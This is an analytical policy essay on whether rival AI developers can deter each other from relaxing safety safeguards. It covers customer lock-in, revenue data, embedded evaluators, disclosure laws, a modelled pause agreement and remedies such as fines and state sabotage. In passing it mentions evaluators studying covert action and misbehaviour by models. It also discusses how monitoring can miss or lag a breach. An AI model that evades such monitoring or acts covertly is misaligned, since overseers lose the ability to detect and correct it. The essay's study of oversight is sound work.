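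Switching costs work differently, because each customer bears its own. In their review of the theory, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain that sellers compete hard for customers they expect to keep, so early discounts use up some of the later profit. A seller with many locked-in customers is also tempted to charge them more, which makes it easier for a rival to win new customers.

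A switching cost also limits what B can gain from each customer. If moving to A would take $20,000 of staff time and A offers an equally good model at cost, B can overcharge the customer by about $20,000 in total, not per year, before the customer would save money by leaving.

### Business customers

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that business customers are strongly locked in. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the automated systems that test and release their software. In PitchBook's view, a better model from a rival would not displace the tool, and switching costs outlast benchmark leads.

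OpenAI's early customers did not protect its revenue lead over Anthropic. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales extended to a full year) was $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of that year it was $9 billion, compared with about $21 billion for OpenAI, and within another six months it was higher than OpenAI's.

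| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | About $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic's first two figures are calculated from the half-year total in its share prospectus and the third-quarter growth rate in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so its figures come from press reports collected in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). The third-quarter figure comes from an anonymous source.

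The two companies also count sales differently, which could make a large difference. Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, but later reports put it at about $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary that relays other outlets' reporting, attributes the gap to partners' revenue. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the ratio of those two estimates would give $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

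Many businesses buy AI from both Anthropic and OpenAI instead of choosing one. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports AI spending by American customers of Ramp, which provides company payment cards. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both companies. That is at least half of those that paid for any AI.

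A year earlier, 16.6% of these firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI's share was unchanged a year later, though some firms may have left and others joined. OpenAI's early start didn't keep Anthropic out, because firms could add a second supplier without dropping the first.

Firms that use both OpenAI and Anthropic can shift their spending between them quickly. Freedom Bunker relays a Wall Street Journal chart of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In the chart, OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 launched in September, then fell to the mid-30s by early December. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so these swings are probably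 larger than those in the whole market.

OpenAI's total sales followed a similar but weaker pattern, surging with GPT-6 and then stalling after GPT-6.2 had a poor reception. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Customers apparently didn't leave in large numbers, but they stopped spending more.

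Vercel, which runs a service like OpenRouter's, found that a model's use halves in about six weeks, according to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). This figure overstates how often customers change supplier, because many move to the same company's next model. Vercel's figures on open-weight models are better evidence of how often customers change supplier. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) reports that these models' share of the text Vercel's customers processed rose from 13% in April to 56% in September, though they accounted for only 14% of spending.

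Contracts don't seem to lock businesses in either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that customers have said their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are "not particularly restrictive". This is hearsay, but it is consistent with how Anthropic charges. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which a customer can reduce without cancelling anything.

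Anthropic's high net revenue retention is weak evidence of lock-in, because it mostly measures how fast the use of AI grew. Anthropic reported a figure of about 900% in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. The figure would be the same if half of them had left and the rest had increased their spending 18-fold.

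Bundling AI with other software may hold business customers more firmly. Google includes its Gemini models in its office software, and Microsoft does the same with Copilot. Ramp (2026) considers these two companies the AI suppliers with lock-in, which comes from their older products. A few months' head start in AI would not give B a comparable position.

### Consumers and governments

Consumers may be harder to win back. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, though nobody outside the company has audited that figure. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than four months before Google began opening its rival chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. OpenAI still holds its position with consumers four years later. The head start may not be the reason, since OpenAI also had the best model for most of 2023 and has kept improving its product.

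Individuals have few reasons to look for another chatbot. Free chatbots cost nothing to keep using, and ChatGPT's record of earlier conversations makes leaving slightly inconvenient. But installing a second chatbot is easy, and some people are doing so. Asianet Newsable reports that the app tracker Sensor Tower found Claude downloads in India had risen more than 15-fold in a year, while ChatGPT's had fallen 21%. The fall doesn't show that existing users are leaving, because downloads measure new users and a popular app has fewer people left to attract.

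Consumer lock-in would also protect the smaller part of OpenAI's income, since most of its revenue now comes from business customers, according to its president. Advertising revenue from ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is about 6% of the company's annualized revenue.

Government agencies probably change suppliers most slowly. They have to run a procurement and approve a product's security before staff can use it, which can take many months. If B won approval first for some sensitive use, it could remain the only supplier well after A had an equally good model. Agencies can avoid this by approving several suppliers at once. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Ramp's figures cover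 businesses, so they don't measure how long government customers stay.

### Computing capacity and control over access

B could lose its early customers and still benefit from the money they paid. If it used that money to reserve chips and data centres, it would keep the capacity for years, and there might be little left for A to buy.

The size of developers' existing computing commitments makes this less worrying. The Wall Street Journal, as carried by Hindustan Times, puts OpenAI's at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. The Indian Express reports a New York Times estimate of up to $807 billion for Anthropic over the coming decade, though some of those agreements are conditional. An extra $10 billion of sales during the response lag would be little more than 1% of either total.

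Neither company depends on this year's sales to pay for capacity. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and Anthropic has about $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Early sales probably matter more for their effect on investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI, with slower sales, cut its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to complete it. If a lead of a few months let B raise tens of billions of dollars more than A, that funding advantage could outlast its lead in customers. But commitments are a burden if sales stall, as OpenAI's did that autumn.

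A developer can also use its lead by choosing who can access its models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor, a popular AI programming tool whose new owner also owns a rival AI developer. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement.

Losing access would hurt most if no other model were as good. If B alone had a much better model, it could refuse to supply any product that A owned, and programmers who wanted the model would have to leave A's product. B would lose most of this power once A caught up, because A could then supply its own products. Some of the programmers who had left might not return, so a short period of exclusive access could still have a lasting effect. Cutting off customers would also hurt B, because other companies that build on its model would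 have a reason to keep a second supplier.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop offering it or add safeguards later. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up that control, because anyone can copy them, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company can lose control even if it limits who receives the weights. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

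Publishing a model creates little lock-in, because other companies can also run it and sell access. This may partly explain why open-weight models account for most of the text on Vercel's service but only a small share of the spending. The danger from a published model does last, however. If the model creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year, the chance over ten years is 18%, whether A responds after a week or a year. If A responds by publishing an equally dangerous model, and the two risks are independent, the chance rises to 33%.

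Matching therefore works here only if the threat stops B from publishing. Once B has published, A has no safety reason to carry out the threat, and B can foresee this. A might borrow the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on marginal risk and argue that its own filters achieve less once criminals can use B's model. That argument holds only while A's model can do no more harm than B's, so it would not justify publishing a more capable one.

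Weak security can have the same result without anyone intending it. If B relaxes the protection of its weights for two months and someone steals them, restoring the protection will not get them back. If A matched B, it would expose its own weights too. A short lapse in this safeguard can do as much damage as a long one, so even a quick and orderly return to joint restraint might come too late.

### How long a response lock-in could defeat

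The earlier formula for surviving leads can show how much commercial lock-in affects the deadline. The table keeps the same illustrative numbers, but assumes that B's advantage comes only from its customers and varies how long that advantage takes to halve.

| Time for B's customer advantage to halve | Critical lag |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 24 months |
| 6 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 13 months |
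| 5 years | 11 months |
| It never fades | 9 months |

Without lock-in, the critical lag is 26 months, and A would lose about two months if customers moved as quickly as Vercel's figure suggests. Other businesses probably belong in the second or third row, and consumers and governments perhaps in the third or fourth, though nobody has measured this well. A response after ten months would be fast enough in all of these cases, but not if the advantage were permanent. A response after 23 months would be fast enough only in the first row.

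If A responds after one month, lock-in would keep that response from deterring B only if the month's head start permanently raised B's yearly payoff from 1 to almost 3, nearly what B earns under joint restraint. The market would have to tip as fast as in the $1 example, and AI markets have shown no sign of tipping that fast. If A took many months to respond, deterrence could plausibly fail because B had reserved capacity with its early income or won a government contract that shut A out. Habit and ordinary switching costs seem strong enough to matter only when a response takes a year or more.

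### Do weaker safeguards bring earlier sales?

The mechanism works only if relaxing its safeguards lets B reach customers earlier. Skipping a safety review would probably let it do so. A less careful company might have released Astra 27 days earlier, as soon as testing suggested Critical cyber capability.

OpenAI said its annualized revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, which implies a rise of about $21 billion, from $29 billion to $50 billion. Even if Astra had caused all of that growth, ignoring such a serious warning and launching it 27 days earlier would have brought in only about $1.5 billion more, or 3% of a year's revenue.

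A company that ignored a longer halt could gain much more. A rival with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI is holding back, could have sold it for months. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn to the reception of GPT-6.2, which they did not connect with safety, so the flat revenue does not show that holding Astra back reduced OpenAI's sales.

Other safeguards may not affect the release date. Monitoring internal research uses computing power but need not delay a finished model, and a company short of chips might be unable to serve many more customers by releasing sooner. An early release also has to be good enough to attract customers, and GPT-6.2 did not raise sales after its release.

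Carelessness could drive customers away, which would reduce the reward for relaxing safeguards, but there is little sign of this so far. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, despite the Hugging Face attack that July. Sales might have grown faster without the attack, but B could reasonably conclude that most business customers would forgive a safety failure if the next model was good enough.

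## What could shorten the lag or shrink the gain?

Developers and governments can make relaxing safeguards first less attractive by shortening the response lag L, lowering the payoff T from relaxing alone, removing the lead that remains after a rival matches, or adding a penalty beyond what a rival can impose by matching. By December 2026, they had worked most on the lag, mainly on detection.

### Evaluators inside the company

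An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company. Earlier evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and OpenAI matched the pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments as one of the evaluators' tasks, and a rival would want that information. In the middle estimate, a response takes ten months, including six for hidden use, detection and confirmation. If evaluators could find and report a relaxation within one month, the whole response would take five months.

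The arrangements made so far are unlikely to be that quick. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm that is also Anthropic's commercial partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such ties. In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

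OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a specific assignment. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Apollo Research is studying covert action by models, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As OpenAI describes them, none of these assignments includes telling the public if management lowers a safeguard.

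An employee who knew of such a decision would find it hard to tip off an evaluator. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when Apollo is approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

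Evaluators also need permission to publish some of what they learn. As thezvi explains, Apollo cannot report what it heard from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, so a refusal could alert a rival. Two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

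Investigating a broad question takes a lot of work. METR's November report on Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of internal data. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A narrower question is whether a company still runs the monitoring it has announced. An evaluator could answer yes or no each month without revealing trade secrets. Neither company is known to have agreed to this.

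### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which limits how long an official relaxation can stay private. A developer that stops following its framework without changing it breaks the law, but someone still has to find out. The act's protection for employees who report serious dangers to the authorities may therefore matter more here than the publication deadline.

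Most of the other duties inform governments and leave rivals in the dark.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who learns, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Teams at work or under agreement at Anthropic and OpenAI | The public, after possible redactions; no general deadline |
| California, changes to a framework | In force | The public, within 30 days |
| California, critical safety incidents | In force | A state office, usually within 15 days |
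| EU AI Act, serious incidents | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state, within 72 hours |

These incident deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so they do little when a company relaxes a safeguard without causing an incident. In late September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that adds a promise to use an external auditor or evaluator. But the promise is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that evaluators still have no uniform set of rules.

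Faster detection makes a race easier to prevent, but in the *Racing to Ruin* model it can at first undermine an agreement to stop one already under way. A fixed standard of detection may not be enough even to prevent a race.

### A response window that shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. It builds on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would declare their computing capacity, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Such inspections could reveal a large secret training run, but they would show little about a model's filters or the length of a safety review. No government is known to inspect private developers' data centres in this way.

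The follower in Gan's scenario is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying. Copying closes about 11% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to make up the six-month lead. This catch-up time, much like nuclear breakout time, is how long the leader has to respond to a secret advance.

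If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats later in the pause can therefore close the same gap faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that time. In the notation used so far, Gan's payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6, but here they are totals for the whole outcome. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, the chance of missing a cheater is e^(−mw). A cheater gets T if the other country misses it and P otherwise. Cheating does not pay if:

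mw ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since the agreement is worth R − P = 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to a finding needed to deter | Payoff after monitoring costs (a race pays 1) |
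|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical window at month 18.9. From then on, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

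Delay after detection makes the agreement end sooner. It lasts until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay. In the middle estimate for AI developers, decision and execution take four months. By interpolation between Gan's figures, an agreement with that delay would last only about four months.

### How far to trust the dates

The window shrinks because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. If capacity doubled every three months, the agreement would end at month 10.9. If the countries also froze their stock of chips, the window would not shrink at all. Gan treats the growth as given, but an inspectorate that can count chips could also enforce a limit on them, so this seems the most promising way to keep the window from shrinking.

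Gan also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by passing the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after the scheduled end of the pause. For the assumption to hold, a temporary lead must be valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it for military purposes.

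A timely finding would also probably be less effective in practice than in the model, where the cheater falls back to P as if it had gained nothing from its secret work. If the cheater kept enough progress to earn 1.5 instead of 1, the critical window would rise to 9.6 months, and the agreement would end at about month nine instead of month 18.9.

Gan says the payoffs and the monitoring cost are invented. When he uses the much higher risks from his own simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat becomes credible only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement lasts until month 10.4. The dates are therefore best read as illustrations. The finding that time to respond shrinks is more robust because it assumes only growing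 research capacity and a fixed gap.

In this model, deterrence can also hold when cheating would usually succeed. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection within the window is enough to deter a country, so one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for raises the chance of detection to only 49%. A government worried about losing control of its future would probably want better odds.

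AI companies are closer rivals than Gan's countries, which makes the problem harder. The recent gap between leading AI companies has had a median of 70 days and a maximum of 103 days. For a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader and nothing to copy, Gan's formula gives catch-up times of two months and 2.8 months for these gaps, both far below 6.9 months. Even with the longer gap, if passing a paused rival were decisive, monitoring would have to cost about 60% less before companies could agree to pause.

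Money is probably not the obstacle for companies. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Gan leaves out the disadvantage of revealing secrets to a rival, which has made some arms control agreements impossible. The dispute over what evaluators may publish suggests that this disadvantage matters more to Anthropic and OpenAI than the money.

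### Deciding in advance

A developer could save time after detection by having its board approve a response beforehand, specifying what evidence is required and which restraint the company would then lift. The developer could save more time by keeping a finished model in reserve. The table combines these steps with evaluators who report within a month. It assumes that prior approval cuts decision time to one week and that a reserve model cuts execution time to one month.

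| Remedies in place | Detection and confirmation | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| Prompt evaluators | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
| Prompt evaluators and prior approval | 1 month | 1 week | 3 months | About 4 months |
| All three | 1 month | 1 week | 1 month | About 10 weeks |

In the earlier calculations, the deadline is nine months if the lead persists and ten weeks if it grows by 49% a year. Prompt work by evaluators would be enough to meet the nine-month deadline, but all three remedies together would only just meet the ten-week one.

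The chips and models that A keeps in reserve for a response would equally let A make a secret advance, so B will expect less warning of one. This is why Gan's clock runs. Thieves can also steal a finished model in storage.

Automatic responses also increase the risk of a false alarm, in which A relaxes its safeguards because it wrongly believes that B has done so, and B then matches A. Unusually fast progress could easily create that false belief. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic coincided with its chief executive's calls for a slower pace, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A rival that saw only the results might have concluded that Anthropic had abandoned its safeguards.

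If false alarms occur once every ten years on average, and a single one permanently ends joint restraint, then restraint is worth the equivalent of 2.7 a year instead of 3, because each developer expects it to end anyway. With less to lose, B is harder to deter, and the original critical lag falls from 26 months to 19 (ignoring false alarms during the lag itself). At one false alarm every two years, it falls to ten months. Prior approval saves about three weeks in the table above, so it would weaken deterrence overall if it caused even one extra false alarm a decade.

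A sensible compromise would be to authorise only reversible steps in advance, such as ending a voluntary delay to training, and to take irreversible steps only after an evaluator has confirmed that a rival has relaxed its safeguards.

### Making each breach less profitable

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined two people who will each give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever gives first might be cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a little money, and stop when the other stops.

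Two developers could apply this to a six-month training delay by agreeing to one month at a time. Each would renew only after evaluators at the other company had confirmed that it had kept to the previous month's delay. If confirmation took another month, a cheater would gain a head start of at most about two months, which would not be worthwhile even if the resulting lead grew by 49% a year. The monthly check also requires each developer to show that it has complied, rather than leaving its rival to discover that it has relaxed, as a matching clause does.

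Developers could also agree on modest limits first and move to stricter ones as monitoring improved, because deterrence can work with a longer response lag when the limits are mild. On the earlier numbers, a measure that slows A by 20% can deter with a lag of up to 20 months, compared with nine months for a full pause. Starting with small steps does not help with a release of model weights or a theft, because a single breach does all the damage.

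Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce T more directly. If each developer received 20% of the other's profits, B would get 3.2 instead of 4 by relaxing alone, because it would give away 0.8 and A would have no profit to share. Relaxing alone would then gain B only 0.2 a year, and the original critical lag would rise from 2.2 years to 4.8. At 25%, B would gain nothing by relaxing first.

Some developers already have a one-way share in a competitor's profits. Google, which builds its own frontier models, held about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in 2025. Competition authorities would object to a larger, mutual arrangement, because companies that share profits have less reason to undercut each other's prices. Shareholders in the more successful company would object too.

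OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a different way to make racing less rewarding. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise covers only careful leaders, who would then not need to cut corners to stay ahead of OpenAI.

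Under this merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI would respond to a rival's lead by withdrawing from the race, which is the opposite of matching. The clause is weak because OpenAI decides which projects share its values, so a rival can hardly rely on qualifying. It might also encourage developers to race early on to become the one that others will help. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause.

### Taking back the lead

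If B would keep some of its lead even after A matched it, A has to respond sooner to deter B, so anything that helps A catch up also helps deter B. B could agree in advance to publish its methods or license its model to A if evaluators found that B had relaxed its safeguards. A court might have to enforce this agreement, because by then B would have strong reasons to refuse.

Tighter security against copying can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on who relaxes its safeguards first. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds almost three months to the follower's 12-month catch-up time, so a restrained leader has longer to respond if the follower cheats. But if the leader relaxes first, the same security prevents the restrained follower from catching up. Strong protection of methods may therefore increase what a leader gains from a breach.

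Regulators have sometimes made companies delete models they built. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs without proper consent. An order like this would make B delete the model it trained during the lag, which A cannot do by changing its own safeguards.

### Penalties from outside

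The most A can do to hurt B by relaxing its own safeguards is to bring about the race in which both earn P, and B may still earn more than P because of its lead. A government can leave B with less than P by taking money from it or closing a market to it. A can keep its safeguards while the government does this, so the public does not end up with two careless developers.

In the formula, a penalty F that B pays at the time of the match adds to the right-hand side:

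(T − R)(e^(ρL) − 1)/ρ + aL/(ρ − k) ≤ (R − P)/ρ + F

With the earlier numbers and a ten-month lag, F must be only 0.37 if the lead persists, or about 12% of what B earns in a year of joint restraint. If the lead grows by 49% a year, F must be 13.7, which is more than four and a half years of those earnings. A penalty that arrives three years after the match has only 22% of its weight, so the fine must be much larger if the court case is slow.

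**Fines.** The largest fines now available are smaller than what a developer could gain by releasing a model early. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about 15 minutes. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Press estimates had OpenAI's 2026 turnover heading for about $35 billion, so the maximum would be roughly $1 billion. Releasing Astra 27 days earlier could have brought in up to $1.5 billion. The main objection to fines is that a company can treat them as a cost of doing business, especially since they come late. California's lawsuit, which ITPro reported in November, came four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years.

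Excluding B from a market would hurt B more. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI made changes. But a government that excludes a leading model also deprives its own businesses of it, and the harm to them grows as they come to depend on AI. Exclusion also doesn't affect a model that B uses only for its own research.

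**Sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence between states through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would disable the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. This threat targets the lead directly and doesn't depend on the attacker having a comparable model.

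The main objection is the risk of escalation. States would have to agree roughly on how much progress justifies an attack and judge that progress from incomplete intelligence. A mistaken attack could start a war, which would be far worse than a mistaken relaxation of safeguards. Companies could not use this remedy without committing serious crimes, so it could support restraint between OpenAI and Anthropic only if a government acted against one of them.

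### Remedies against a compounding lead

The table shows how much each remedy lengthens the deadline under the earlier numbers. In the third row, B earns nothing for a year after A responds, but its lead keeps growing.

| Remedy added to matching | Critical lag if the lead persists | Critical lag if it grows by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| Each developer receives 20% of the other's profits | 14 months | 13 weeks |
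| A one-year exclusion from the market | 15 months | 13 weeks |
| A fine worth a year of joint restraint | 16 months | 17 weeks |
| B loses everything it gained | 26 months | 26 months |

If B's lead persists without compounding, each of these remedies would make a ten-month response fast enough. If the lead compounds, profit sharing, a temporary exclusion and even a very large fine would add only a few weeks to the time A has to respond, because most of the lead's value comes in later years. A government could do better by keeping B out of the market until A caught up, but A might never catch up if B kept using its model for research. Monthly verification would still help because it limits the lead before there is much to compound.

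Removing the lead looks by far the most effective, but B's researchers would still know how to build the model after being ordered to delete it. If they kept half of the lead as know-how and it grew at the same rate, A would have 19 weeks to respond instead of 26 months. A government would also have to stop B from rebuilding the model, for example by limiting B's use of chips until A caught up, and it would need inspectors in B's data centres to check.
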